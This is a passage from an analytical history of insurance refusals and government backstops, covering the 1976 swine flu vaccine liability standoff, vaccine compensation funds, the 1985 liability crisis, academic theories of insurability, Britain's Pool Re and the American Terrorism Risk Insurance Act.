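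Under pressure from Congress, the insurers tried in July to build a pool. According to the chapter *Legislation*, domestic companies agreed to cover the first layer of losses for high premiums, but no insurer at home or abroad would cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer. One insurance executive told Neustadt and Fineberg, who wrote the chapter, that if the danger was real, "the government should take the risk; it certainly could, we couldn't."

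The health department could not promise to pay, because federal law bars agencies from making open-ended commitments without Congress's approval. The manufacturers kept 100 million doses unbottled in vats. At the start of August, newspapers reported a deadly lung disease among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. By the time laboratories established that it was not flu, a bill was moving through Congress, and Ford signed it on 12 August.

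### Who paid under the 1976 Act

The 1976 Act required anyone harmed by the vaccine to claim against the United States instead of the manufacturer. The government paid from the first dollar and could then recover its costs from a manufacturer that had been negligent, whereas under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 private insurers paid first and the government second. Judges decided the cases without juries, and lawyers could take no more than 25% of an award.

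More than 60 insurers then sold the four manufacturers $220 million of cover against the government's right to recover from them, above $10 million that the manufacturers held themselves. The government reimbursed the $8.65 million premium. Staats expected nearly all of it to be profit, because the Congressional Budget Office forecast that the government would recover only $2.58 million. A few weeks earlier, insurers could not place cover above $12.5 million per manufacturer. The vaccine had not changed since then, but the insurers no longer had to fight the lawsuits.

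The dispute also delayed the first deliveries from July to October. The epidemic never arrived, but if it had, the delay could have caused many deaths. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December, after about 45 million people had received the vaccine, because doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. In *Vaccines and Product Liability*, Edmund Kitch, a law professor who served on a national committee on vaccine supply, puts the number of excess cases at fewer than 250.

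By December 1978 claimants had asked for $3.16 billion, and the government had paid $36,600, according to GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* (1979). Payments grew after the government decided that people with Guillain-Barré did not have to prove negligence. In practice it paid those whose symptoms began within ten weeks of the injection. By the end of 1983 it had paid more than $73 million, less than $2 per person vaccinated. Kitch counts more than 750 successful claims. This was about three times the number of cases above the normal rate, because nobody could tell which patients would have fallen ill without the vaccine.

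The table compares the rate of claims with past experience and with the official's estimate, assuming each claim would cost $10,000 to defend.

| | Doses | Claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccine, 1970–75 | over 70 million | under 20 | under 1 in 3.5 million |
| Implied by the $9.5 billion estimate | 200 million | 950,000 | 1 in 210 |
| Swine flu programme | 45 million | over 4,000 | about 1 in 11,000 |

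The insurers were right that the campaign would bring out claimants, who came forward at more than 300 times the old rate, but they greatly overestimated the cost. At the same cost per person vaccinated, 200 million doses would have led to payments of about $325 million, or 3% of the official's lower figure. The comparison is rough because the official was estimating legal costs, while the $73 million went to claimants. The government also had an easier time than a manufacturer would have had because, as the National Research Council points out, it faced no juries or state courts and left the defence largely to a small office of lawyers. Even so, private litigation would have had to cost about 30 times as much to reach $9.5 billion, which is hard to believe.

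David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control at the time, and his colleague Donald Millar recall that after insurers refused coverage, the public heard the demand for indemnity as "There's something wrong with this vaccine." They blame that impression for much of the suspicion that followed (Sencer and Millar 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). The insurers, however, had argued that they would lose money even if the vaccine harmed nobody.

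### The 1986 compensation scheme and the PREP Act

The 1976 Act covered one vaccine for one season. Makers of childhood vaccines still faced lawsuits, and in 1984 a Kansas jury returned a $10 million verdict over a polio vaccine and an Idaho jury returned a $1.1 million verdict over a whooping cough vaccine. *Products in a Pandemic*, a 2020 article on liability for medical products, attributes the next reform to the government's exposure to unlimited damages after 1976. That seems doubtful because the bill was only $73 million, and the childhood vaccine verdicts are a more likely cause.

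The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a fund, paid for by an excise tax on each dose, that began taking claims in 1988. Claimants go to a special court and do not have to prove fault. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it, much as the government had done with its ten-week rule. The Act caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000. After about 30 years the fund had compensated 6,313 claims and paid more than $4 billion, including lawyers' fees (ISHN's *Federal vaccine court quietly pays out billions*). Between 2006 and 2023 it compensated just over 10,000 claims from more than 5 billion doses, according to *Dispelling Vaccine Legal Myths*. That is about two claims per million doses, although the agency that runs the program puts the rate at one per million.

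The fund works because vaccine injuries are rare and largely independent. It would fail if a court or an agency accepted that vaccines caused some common disorder. According to slides published by IZ Summit Partners, a vaccination coalition, awarding $100,000 to each of 5.4 million Americans with autism would cost $540 billion, more than 100 times the size of the fund. Research has found no link between vaccines and autism, but the fund's solvency depends on officials continuing to follow that research.

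In 2005 Congress passed the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act, which lets the health secretary give the makers of vaccines and other emergency products immunity from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct. When another swine flu appeared in 2009, manufacturers could start production without a stand-off like that of 1976, as Pink Sheet's *Swine Flu Vaccines Likely to Be Shielded From Tort Claims* (2009) anticipated.

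The immunity left injured people with a much smaller fund, which pays mainly for medical bills and lost income that other insurance does not cover. ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* reports that the fund had paid 51 claims worth nearly $6.5 million, of which about $419,000 was for COVID-19 products. A list from HRSA (2025), the agency that runs both funds, includes a payment of $30.93 for Guillain-Barré syndrome. The PREP Act solved the manufacturers' insurance problem by removing their liability, and people who suffer rare injuries bear much of the remaining loss.

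### The crisis of 1985 and 1986

Premiums for general liability insurance in the United States roughly tripled between 1984 and 1986, and many buyers got less cover. Insurers cut the cover of the city of Hartford, Connecticut, from $31 million to $4 million, according to *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis*. Some insurers also began to count legal expenses toward the policy limit, which ended the uncapped legal costs they had feared in 1976.

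Pollution cover almost disappeared. Since 1973 the standard business policy had excluded pollution unless it was "sudden and accidental", but some courts had applied that exception to slow leaks. In 1980 the Superfund law made companies pay to clean up waste they had dumped decades earlier, often legally. Insurers then faced claims on policies they had priced before the law existed. In 1986 they rewrote the standard policy to exclude nearly all pollution.

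Large companies responded by pooling their own money. The insurance broker Marsh & McLennan and the bank J.P. Morgan organised ACE in 1985 with 34 founding companies, and 68 companies founded XL the following year. Both were close to mutuals at first. ACE covered only losses above roughly $100 million, and XL covered a layer of losses below that. Their policies sent disputes to arbitration in London, so American juries would not decide them.

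No government put money into either insurer. Congress did pass a law in 1986 that let smaller businesses with similar risks form joint insurers that could operate nationwide under one state's rules. But cities and clinics could not raise capital as industrial companies could, and many went without cover or cut services.

### Tort law or the capital cycle

George Priest of Yale Law School blamed the courts in *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987). Since the 1960s judges had made manufacturers liable for more and more injuries, partly on the theory that a company could insure itself and spread the cost over its customers. In effect, buyers had to purchase accident insurance with every product. Priest argued that this made the pools of insured companies too varied, so adverse selection drove the safer companies to self-insure. If enough of them leave, the insurance market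 collapses.

The economist Ralph Winter and others explained the crisis instead by changes in insurers' capital. In the early 1980s interest rates were high, and insurers cut premiums to attract money they could invest. Then rates fell, claims exceeded forecasts, and the losses reduced insurers' capital. Raising outside capital is expensive because investors cannot easily tell whether an insurer's old policies will produce further losses. So insurers sold less cover at higher prices until profits had rebuilt their capital, and then competition pushed prices down again.

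Premiums alone cannot show which account is right. With the extra return of 10 percentage points used earlier, the pricing formula gives a premium of about $118 million for an insurer with expected claims of $100 million and a one-in-200-year loss of $300 million. If a shortage of capital raises the extra return to 50 points, the premium rises to about $167 million even though claims have not changed. The premium rises by the same amount if the extra return stays at 10 points and courts make every claim 41% more expensive.

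The timing fits Winter's explanation better. Courts had been expanding liability for two decades, but premiums tripled in two years and were falling again by 1988, even though the courts had not cut liability back to a similar extent. Canada had a crisis too, although its Supreme Court had capped damages for pain and suffering in 1978. The city of Mississauga, Ontario, paid double the premium for less than half the cover. ACE and XL also prospered, which would have been unlikely if the risks had been impossible to price. They later sold shares to the public and became ordinary commercial insurers.

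Priest's account better explains where the crisis struck. A shortage of capital alone should have squeezed most kinds of cover, but liability was hit hardest, and there a court ruling years later can change what an old policy costs. *The Causes of the Insurance Crisis* concludes that no single explanation is enough and that the legal climate was the main long-term cause. That seems right for the long term, but capital better explains the sudden jump. The distinction mattered to legislators because the two causes call for different remedies. *The Liability Insurance Crisis* (Cohen and Whiteman, 1987), a briefing for Congress, lists caps on damages and limits on lawyers' fees among the proposals, and these do little for an insurer that is short of capital.

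An insurer's refusal to cover a harm is weak evidence that the harm is enormous. Insurers refused to cover the swine flu vaccine because they overestimated the legal costs many times over, and in 1985 they cut Hartford's cover by 87% without a comparable rise in the city's risks. How long a refusal lasts is better evidence. General liability cover came back within a few years, while the pollution exclusion is still in the standard policy. Insurers did return to covering pollution, but through separate policies with their own limits, which they could price after inspecting the site. These policies mostly excluded contamination that a company already knew about, so the cost of the old dumps stayed with the companies that had used them or, if those companies had gone bankrupt, with the government.

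## 1982 to 2004: Theories of what makes a risk uninsurable

The refusals of 1957, 1976 and 1985 each had their own history, but from 1982 economists and sociologists looked for a general explanation of why insurers refuse risks. They proposed four main reasons: the harm is too large, the odds are too uncertain, the losses are too closely correlated, or insurers are temporarily short of capital.

### Berliner's nine criteria

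In 1982, Baruch Berliner, who worked for the reinsurer Swiss Re, published a checklist of nine tests that a risk must pass to be fully insurable. Insurers still use the checklist, most recently for generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025). *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012) sorts the tests into three groups.

| Group | Criterion | Condition for insurability |
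|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | 1. Randomness | Losses are independent and predictable |
| | 2. Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst single event |
| | 3. Average loss per event | Moderate |
| | 4. Loss frequency | Losses happen often |
| | 5. Information | Moral hazard and adverse selection are not excessive |
| Market | 6. Premium | Earns the insurer an adequate return, and buyers can afford it |
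| | 7. Cover limits | Acceptable to both sides |
| Societal | 8. Public policy | The cover fits society's values |
| | 9. Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover |

Biener and Eling disagree with Berliner about how often losses should occur. They argue that an insurer needs many policyholders rather than frequent losses, because handling frequent claims can cost more than the cover is worth.

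Satellite launches fit the actuarial criteria poorly because they are few, the loss is large, and insurers have little past experience from which to estimate the odds. Insurers cover satellites anyway, and in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) attribute this to insurers' confidence about how much they would lose if a launch failed. Meeting the criterion for maximum loss can make up for failing others.

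Underground fuel tanks did not easily meet the market criteria, because a premium high enough for insurers was more than a small petrol station could afford. In the early 1990s the United States had about 1.5 million regulated tanks, and the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that at least a quarter were leaking. The law required owners to show that they could pay $1 million in damages. Few insurers would sell the cover, so states set up funds, financed by taxes on fuel distributors and fees on owners. By one estimate the funds charged a tenth of the commercial price.

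Ransom insurance can fail the societal criteria even where insurers are willing to sell it. Insurers at Lloyd's of London have sold it for decades, so its price and limits evidently suit both insurers and buyers, but Italy banned it in 1991 to make kidnapping less profitable.

Berliner gave no weights for the nine tests, so two insurers can fill in the same checklist and reach different decisions. This is consistent with his *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (1984), which treats uncertainty as depending partly on the observer. Some uncertainty comes from ignorance, and some from processes that nobody can forecast. A test costing about $1,000 would find a leaking tank, for example, but no test available to an insurer gives the date of the next large earthquake.

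### Beck's argument from insurance

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck drew a much larger conclusion from insurers' refusals. In *Risk Society* (1986) and the writings that followed, he argued that modern industry had created hazards that its own institutions could no longer manage, and he offered private insurance as the test. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Private insurers judge risks with their own money, so their verdict deserves more trust than that of the engineers and companies promoting a technology.
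2. Private insurers refuse to cover nuclear, chemical and genetic hazards.
3. They refuse because nobody can calculate, contain or compensate the harm.
4. So the absence of private cover marks the hazards that are beyond control.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't rely on the technology's opponents. If a company says its plant is safe and an insurer won't insure it, the doubt comes from another business.

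Insurers risk their own money, but their employees decide which risks to take. Jaffee suggested that these employees may turn down risks the owners would accept, because they stand to lose their jobs in a bankruptcy. Employees also sometimes accept risks too readily, so the low price of liability cover in the early 1980s is not evidence that the risks were small.

Beck's claim that insurers refuse these hazards is only partly true. American insurers have covered reactors since 1957, up to a limit, and they returned to pollution with separate policies after the exclusion of 1986. In Germany, insurers and reinsurers from across Europe formed a pool to cover drug companies. Biotechnology companies also buy liability cover, although some insurers exclude genetically modified crops. But no private insurer offers to cover the full loss from an accident like Fukushima, so Beck's claim would have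 been stronger if it had been about limits on cover.

The third premise is the weakest. Cleaning up after a leaking fuel tank cost from $7,500 for a small leak to more than $1 million for major damage. Owners could prevent leaks with ordinary engineering, but most insurers would not cover them. In 1976 insurers refused to cover a vaccine that caused few injuries because they feared the legal bills. Both hazards were controllable, so Beck's test would have given a false warning about petrol stations.

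The Japanese case supports him better. Japan's private insurers excluded earthquakes and tsunamis from nuclear cover decades before a tsunami wrecked Fukushima Daiichi. But they had reason to exclude these perils at every plant, however high its sea wall, because one earthquake could bring claims from all over a region.

The Canadian sociologists Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle answered Beck in 2004 with a study of insurers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They found that insurers covered terrorism with very little knowledge of the odds, relying instead on limits, exclusions and higher prices, and pressing governments to bear part of the losses.

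This is good evidence against the idea that insurers need a calculable probability. It is weaker evidence against Beck's fear of unlimited harm, because by late 2002 the American government had agreed to pay most of the largest terrorism losses. The insurers' own think tank, the Geneva Association, partly agreed with him. According to World Insurance Report's *The limits of insurability*, it warned after the attacks that insurers had to consider the largest possible loss as well as the largest probable one, and that some losses were too large for private insurers to cover.

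### What actuaries charge for not knowing

Beck, Ericson and Doyle reasoned from how insurers behaved, while Howard Kunreuther of the Wharton School and Robin Hogarth of the University of Chicago ran experiments on the people who set insurance prices. Kunreuther and Hogarth called a probability ambiguous if the data were too sparse to estimate it or experts disagreed about it.

In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992), Hogarth and Kunreuther asked members of the American actuaries' society to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty covering a $100 repair on each of 100,000 computers. Some actuaries were told that the chance of a breakdown was well established, and others that experts disagreed widely about it. Some were told that breakdowns were independent, and others that either all the computers would fail or none would. Of the 1,165 actuaries who received a questionnaire,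 463 sent back valid answers, with 14 to 22 for each version. The table gives the median price as a multiple of the expected loss.

| Chance of breakdown | Independent, odds known | Independent, odds ambiguous | All fail together, odds known | All fail together, odds ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 11.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

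Part of the surcharge makes sense, because an error in the estimated chance of a breakdown affects every warranty at once. Suppose half the experts put that chance at 0.5% and half at 1.5%. The best estimate is 1%, or 1,000 broken computers, but the actual number will be close to either 500 or 1,500. If the experts all correctly put the chance at 1%, the number would typically be within about 30 of 1,000. Uncertainty about the odds therefore makes independent losses behave like correlated ones. An actuary who charges $2 instead of $1 per computer collects $200,000, which would cover the $150,000 bill if the chance is 1.5%.

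The same reasoning fails when all the computers break down together, because the manufacturer then pays either nothing or $10 million. If the experts' average estimate is 1%, the chance of paying $10 million is 1% whether or not they agree. Hogarth and Kunreuther show that an insurer who follows standard expected utility theory, however cautious, should charge the same price in both cases. But the actuaries' median price rose from $1.22 per computer when the experts agreed to $11.11 when they disagreed, the largest surcharge they added.

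The actuaries' notes suggest how this happened. When the odds were known, one actuary priced a 35% chance of losing $100,000 at the expected loss of $35,000. When the odds were ambiguous, the same actuary multiplied by 1.25, labelled the extra a "Conf factor" and charged $43,750. Such a rule is easy to defend to a superior, but nobody derived the 1.25 from anything. If an underwriter and a reinsurer each add another 25% without knowing about the actuary's markup, the price reaches almost twice the expected loss.

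A surcharge can also protect insurers from the winner's curse. When insurers with uncertain estimates compete, the customer tends to choose the one with the lowest estimate, which is probably too low. Each insurer therefore has reason to add a margin, which should grow with the disagreement among experts. This may explain why insurers add a surcharge, but probably not a ninefold one.

Kunreuther and colleagues then surveyed the underwriters who decide whether to sell a policy. They received 171 questionnaires from 43 companies. For a tank with a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage, the average premium was about $17,500 when both figures were firm, $27,000 when the probability was ambiguous, and $32,300 when the damage was uncertain as well. The expected loss was $10,000 in every case. Reinsurers showed the same pattern, though only 9% of them replied.

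The survey's questions were hypothetical, with no money at stake and no competitor to undercut a high quote, and the groups were small. Its results are therefore better evidence that ambiguity raises prices than of how much it raises them in a real market.

The researchers' interviews with reinsurers may matter more for catastrophes than the prices do. Reinsurers said they would probably cover a risk that was new to them or that experts disagreed about, though they might charge more for it. They tended to decline at any price if they suspected that someone was withholding something important, or if they could not tell how good the information was. In the actuaries' survey, too, the six people who refused to insure at all had all received ambiguous versions. The reinsurers' distinction fits the tank market, where an owner may know about a leak that the insurer cannot see.

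### Capital for the rare year

In a 1997 article in the Journal of Risk and Insurance, Jaffee and the economist Thomas Russell set out to explain why private insurers avoided earthquakes, hurricanes and floods, although demand was high and policyholders could do little to cause the event. In an earlier working paper, *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks*, they accepted that the probabilities were imprecise, but argued that the main cause was that insurers could not arrange enough capital to pay for a large loss.

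Premiums arrive steadily, but the loss arrives all at once, perhaps in the first year. In the earlier example of a $10 billion loss with a 1% chance each year, an insurer that sets aside the expected loss of $100 million a year and earns 5% interest needs about 37 years to build up $10 billion. There is a 31% chance that the disaster happens before then.

American rules lengthened the time an insurer needed to build a disaster fund. Reimer's synopsis of the article, *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets, and Uninsurable Risk*, lists several obstacles. Accounting rules did not let an insurer dedicate a reserve to a disaster that had not happened, so the money it kept back was taxed as profit. Reinsurance was too scarce to fill the gap, and state regulators held premiums down. A company holding billions in cash would also have attracted a buyer who wanted to use the cash for something else.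 If tax takes 35% of both the premiums and the interest, the fund needs 56 years to reach $10 billion, and the chance of a disaster in the meantime rises to 43%.

California both required home insurers to offer earthquake cover and controlled their prices. After the Northridge earthquake in 1994, insurers with 93% of the market stopped selling home insurance or severely restricted it, because they could not sell it without offering earthquake cover.

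Jaffee and Russell proposed letting insurers build up dedicated reserves without a tax penalty. That would probably help, but Berkshire Hathaway's contract with the California Earthquake Authority suggests it would not be enough. Berkshire already had the capital, and Warren Buffett's large shareholding protected it from a takeover, yet it charged 6.3 times the expected loss. An insurer with plenty of capital can still charge a high price if few others can match it. Froot's *The Limited Financing of Catastrophe Risk* (1997) offered eight explanations for why insurers passed so little catastrophe risk on to reinsurers, and no single reform would address all of them.

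### Should the state be the insurer of last resort?

A government seems well placed to cover a disaster that strikes before an insurance fund is full, because it can borrow $10 billion the day after an earthquake and repay the debt over decades. An American consortium of insurers, which stood to gain from the arrangement, asked for a federal earthquake corporation roughly along these lines. The corporation would also have paid no tax on its reserves. Kunreuther and colleagues described a version with three layers, in which owners bear the first losses, private insurers and mutual pools bear the next, and a government agency covers losses above a threshold such as $10 billion in return for a fee. They expected insurers to sell cover at lower prices if they knew their maximum loss.

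A government's ability to spread a loss over decades by borrowing depends on its power to stop people from leaving the scheme. At 4%, the interest on a $10 billion debt is $400 million a year, four times the $100 million that the scheme collects, so premiums at that level would never repay it. The government would have to raise premiums or tax people outside the scheme. A private insurer could try to recover its loss from later customers, but they would leave for a competitor with no old debts.

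George Priest, who blamed the courts for the crisis of 1985, thought governments were bad insurers of catastrophes. In *The Government, the Market, and the Problem of Catastrophic Loss* (1996), he attacks the idea, popularised by the Yale scholar Guido Calabresi, that a ruinous loss becomes trivial if enough people share it. Priest replies that sharing a loss moves it to other people, whereas pooling independent risks makes the total more predictable. The pool doesn't need to be as large as the state, just as a pollster can question about 1,000 voters instead of 80 million. Priest adds that governments have to accept everyone, dislike charging risky people more, and face political pressure to pay generously.

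His evidence comes from federal aid to farmers. After the 1993 floods, a Missouri farmer received $200,000 for a property, including its house and equipment, that had cost $138,000 three weeks before the flood. Three counties received 45% of the national aid for lost turnip greens, though none had reported growing any before the programme existed. The formula gave farmers little reason to insure, since after a total loss those with crop insurance received aid worth about 42% of the expected crop's value and those without it received 39%.

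Those cases are a strong warning about free aid after the event. They are less relevant to a backstop that charges premiums, and Priest recommends premiums and deductibles if governments insist on helping. His polling example also assumes independent losses, while the dispute is about correlated ones. He does not discuss spreading a loss over time, which is the best argument for a government backstop.

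The cost of a disaster doesn't need to be spread over decades if the insurance industry's existing capital can pay for it in the year it happens. J. David Cummins, an insurance economist at Wharton, and his colleagues estimated that American insurers could have paid at least 80% of the claims from a $100 billion catastrophe in 1991 and at least 93% in 1997. If the losses fell mainly on insurers in Florida's position, the figures were 72% and 90%. Cummins and his colleagues concluded that the unpaid share was too small to justify federal reinsurance.

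Whether Cummins is right depends mostly on the size of the loss. His case is persuasive for a $100 billion hurricane, although insurers that paid in full would have little capital left for the next storm. A loss of several trillion dollars would exhaust the industry many times over, and the growth in capital between 1991 and 1997 does not change that. Priest's complaint about weak incentives becomes more serious as losses grow, because a larger public promise to pay leaves less reason to take care.

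### Telling the explanations apart

Outsiders cannot tell from a refusal alone which theory is correct, but the theories lead to different expectations about which layers of cover insurers will sell, how prices will move, and what would lead insurers to offer cover again.

| Explanation | What one would observe | What would restore cover | Closest example so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too large | Insurers sell the lower layers readily and nothing above a certain amount | A legal cap, or another payer for the top layer | Reactors in 1957 |
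| Too uncertain | Insurers refuse even small limits, or their quotes differ widely | Inspections, data, or an end to open-ended obligations | Fuel tanks; the swine flu vaccine |
| Too correlated | Insurers cover one customer but restrict the total in one area, or exclude the shared cause | Reinsurers whose other risks are unrelated | Earthquakes in California |
| Temporarily short of capital | Prices jump after large losses, even where the odds haven't changed, and fall within a few years | Time and new investors | General liability in 1985 |

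In *On the Pricing of Intermediated Risks*, Froot and O'Connell examined American catastrophe reinsurance from 1970 to 1994 and found that it generally cost more than its fair value, particularly after large disasters. They attributed much of the excess to reinsurers' high cost of capital.

Most real refusals to insure fit more than one row of the table. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, insurers had less capital and had also seen how many houses one earthquake could damage, so we can't tell from their retreat that year alone whether correlated losses or a shortage of capital caused it. A better test would be to track the price of insurance for several years after capital had recovered and measure how much of the increase remained.

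Reactors are harder to classify. The American private limit is lower in real terms than it was in 1957, and 69 years is too long for a temporary shortage of capital. Insurers could presumably risk more than $500 million on a site if paid enough, but reactor owners have no reason to buy more than the law requires, because their liability stops at the cap. Larger policies may therefore be missing as much because of low demand as because of limited supply.

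## 1992 to 2026: Terrorism, Pool Re and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

Before the 1990s most commercial property policies in Britain and the United States covered terrorism at no separate charge. Reinsurers stopped covering it in Britain after a single bomb in 1992, and in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both governments then created a state backstop. The British scheme collects premiums in advance and has built up a fund, while the American one collects nothing until after an attack.

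### The City of London bombs

On 10 April 1992 the Provisional IRA, which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, exploded a truck bomb outside the Baltic Exchange, a shipping market in the City of London. The bomb killed three people, and early estimates put the damage at about £800 million.

Reinsurers then announced that they would exclude terrorism in mainland Britain from contracts renewing on 1 January 1993. In November 1992 the insurers' trade association warned that its members would largely stop covering terrorist damage to commercial property. One insurer might hold policies on dozens of office towers within a square mile, and without reinsurance it would have to pay for any damage to them from its own capital. Nobody could estimate the odds of another bomb, because they depended on the decisions of a small group that had just found a very effective target.

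In December 1992 the government agreed to act as reinsurer of last resort. Parliament had not yet passed the necessary law when the IRA exploded a second truck bomb, in Bishopsgate, on 24 April 1993. It killed one person, and early estimates of the damage reached £1 billion. The new scheme applied from the start of the year, so it paid about £260 million towards the claims. The Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act became law in May.

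### How Pool Re works

Pool Re is a mutual whose members are insurers. It reinsures them for terrorist damage to commercial property in Great Britain and for the income that businesses lose because of that damage. Northern Ireland has a separate compensation scheme. In the original design, premiums depended on a property's value and location, and rates were highest in central London. Members had to offer terrorism cover to any commercial customer who asked for it. The customer had to insure all its properties or none. This protected the pool against adverse selection, because a company could not buy cover for its London headquarters and leave out its warehouses in Wales.

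After an attack, the Treasury decides whether to certify it as terrorism, and a tribunal can overrule a refusal. Pool Re's member insurers pay the first layer of the loss. Their joint retention was £30 million per event in 2003 and £100 million by 2006, and it has risen since. Pool Re pays the next layer from its fund and from private reinsurance. If that money runs out, the Treasury pays the rest without limit, and Pool Re repays the Treasury from later premiums.

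Suppose an attack cost £10 billion when the members' retention was £100 million and Pool Re had £7 billion, roughly the size of its fund in recent years. The Treasury would pay the remaining £2.9 billion. If premiums brought in £300 million a year and Pool Re had no other costs, it would need almost ten years to repay the Treasury. But British businesses don't have to buy terrorism cover, so customers in low-risk towns could drop out and leave those in London to pay most of the bill.

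Pool Re has never had to call on the Treasury. It has paid a little over £600 million in claims, most of it for IRA bombs in the 1990s. Since 2015 it has paid the Treasury about half of its premium income in return for the guarantee. Its fund is more than ten times as large as all the claims in its history, but this does not prove that Pool Re charges too much. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers about £22 billion at the exchange rate of the time, and a loss that large in London would be three times the size of the fund.

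Parliament and Pool Re have widened the cover as events exposed gaps. At first it applied only to fire and explosion. After September 2001 Pool Re extended it to nearly all causes of damage, including chemical, biological and nuclear contamination. Since April 2018 it has also covered physical damage that terrorists cause by hacking, such as a fire started by tampering with a factory's control system. Property insurers had been excluding cyberattacks, so a company with terrorism cover could still have had no claim for that fire. The extension doesn't cover lost data, or income lost without physical damage.

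After the London Bridge attack in June 2017, police closed nearby Borough Market for 11 days, and traders whose stalls were undamaged could not claim for lost sales. A 2019 law allowed Pool Re to reinsure such losses. Since April 2025 Pool Re has reinsured each member's whole terrorism portfolio under one treaty instead of policy by policy, and members have had more freedom to set their own prices.

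### The losses of 11 September 2001

The 9/11 attacks cost insurers about $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars. Hemenway (2026) explains in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* that commercial policies covered terrorism either by naming it or by not mentioning it. Insurers had not priced the second kind of cover, known as silent cover.

The claims fell on normally separate parts of the industry. Business interruption cost about $11 billion and the Twin Towers themselves about $3.6 billion. Insurers also paid life insurance claims and covered other buildings, injured workers, aircraft, airline liability and cancelled events. An insurer might have set a sensible limit on each kind of policy without adding up what one attack could cost it across all of them. Lloyd's of London alone paid almost $8 billion, according to its letter to Congress in the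 Congressional Record (2026).

Even a written limit could be unclear. Larry Silverstein, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center, had property cover of about $3.55 billion per occurrence. He argued that the two aircraft were two occurrences, which entitled him to two full payments. Juries reached different answers for different insurers because the policy wordings differed, and the insurers eventually paid about $4.55 billion in total.

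Reinsurers bore much of the industry's loss, and when many of their contracts ended on 31 December 2001, they excluded terrorism from the new ones. Primary insurers needed permission from state regulators to do the same, and by February 2002 regulators in 45 states had given it. Under the standard wording, the exclusion applied only if an attack cost the industry more than $25 million or killed or seriously injured at least 50 people, so insurers still covered small attacks. They could not exclude terrorism from workers' compensation, because state laws require employers to pay for injuries at work whatever the cause.

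Insurers were refusing terrorism cover because their estimate of the worst case had changed and they had no useful record from which to judge how often it might happen. The loss had not ruined them. It equalled roughly a tenth of the capital of American property and liability insurers, and much of it fell on foreign reinsurers. Lloyd's says it led the development of a separate American market for terrorism cover within days of the attacks, so buyers could get some cover, though at high prices and with limits far below the value of a skyscraper.

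### Did the lack of cover stop construction?

Lenders usually require insurance on the buildings they finance, so a gap in cover can stop an otherwise sound project. Supporters of the American backstop say such a gap did stop projects. Letters in the Congressional Record describe commercial property finance as coming to "a virtual halt", and Representative Emanuel Cleaver told the House that rebuilding in New York stalled.

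The best-known figure comes from a 2002 survey by the Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry group that was lobbying for a backstop. It found that owners had delayed or cancelled $15.5 billion of projects in 17 states for lack of terrorism insurance. In September 2002 the rating agency Moody's, which had less at stake, downgraded about $4.5 billion of bonds backed by mortgages on large buildings, citing inadequate terrorism cover. But the United States had been in recession from March to November 2001, and demand for offices and hotels was still weak in 2002, so the lack of insurance alone probably explains few of the stalled projects.

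In *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (2004), Jeffrey Brown, J. David Cummins and colleagues measured how share prices reacted to 13 events leading up to the backstop becoming law. They looked at industries that should have benefited, including construction, banking and property. If a shortage of insurance had been holding those industries back, good news about the bill should have raised their share prices, but the effect was mostly negative.

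Share prices are an imperfect test because they barely move on news that investors already expect. Investors may also have assumed that the government would rescue uninsured companies after another attack, and the study suggests that the law made such a rescue less likely. Still, if construction had depended on the backstop as heavily as its supporters claim, share prices should have risen somewhat. The lack of cover probably delayed some large projects in big cities, but the evidence that it held back the whole economy is weak.

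Airlines faced a more immediate threat. After the attacks, aviation insurers gave seven days' notice that they would limit cover for harm to people and property on the ground from war or terrorism to $50 million per event. Leasing companies and airports demanded far more cover, so airlines around the world might have had to stop flying from 24 September. Congress passed a law that let the government insure airlines above the new limit, and European governments gave similar guarantees. The American law also limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to the amount of their insurance and set up a fund for the victims.

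Governments stepped in within days, so there was no widespread grounding of flights for lack of insurance. Aviation is also a rare case in which a backstop has ended. The American programme for airlines closed in December 2014, after private insurers had started offering high limits again, and airlines bought private cover and kept flying.

### How the American Act divides a loss

President George W. Bush signed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) on 26 November 2002. It requires insurers that sell commercial property and liability policies to offer terrorism cover on broadly the same terms as the rest of the policy, but customers don't have to buy it (InsureReinsure law blog, 2026). The Act excludes some kinds of insurance, such as commercial vehicle, medical malpractice, life and health policies.

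The government contributes only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million in the year. Each insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of its premiums from the previous year in the lines that the Act covers. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%. For an insurer with premiums P and certified losses L that exceed its deductible:

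insurer's share = 0.2P + 0.2(L − 0.2P)

government's share = 0.8(L − 0.2P)

An insurer with $2 billion of premiums has a deductible of $400 million. If a certified attack costs it $5 billion, the insurer pays the deductible plus 20% of the remaining $4.6 billion, which is $920 million, for a total of $1.32 billion. The government pays the other $3.68 billion.

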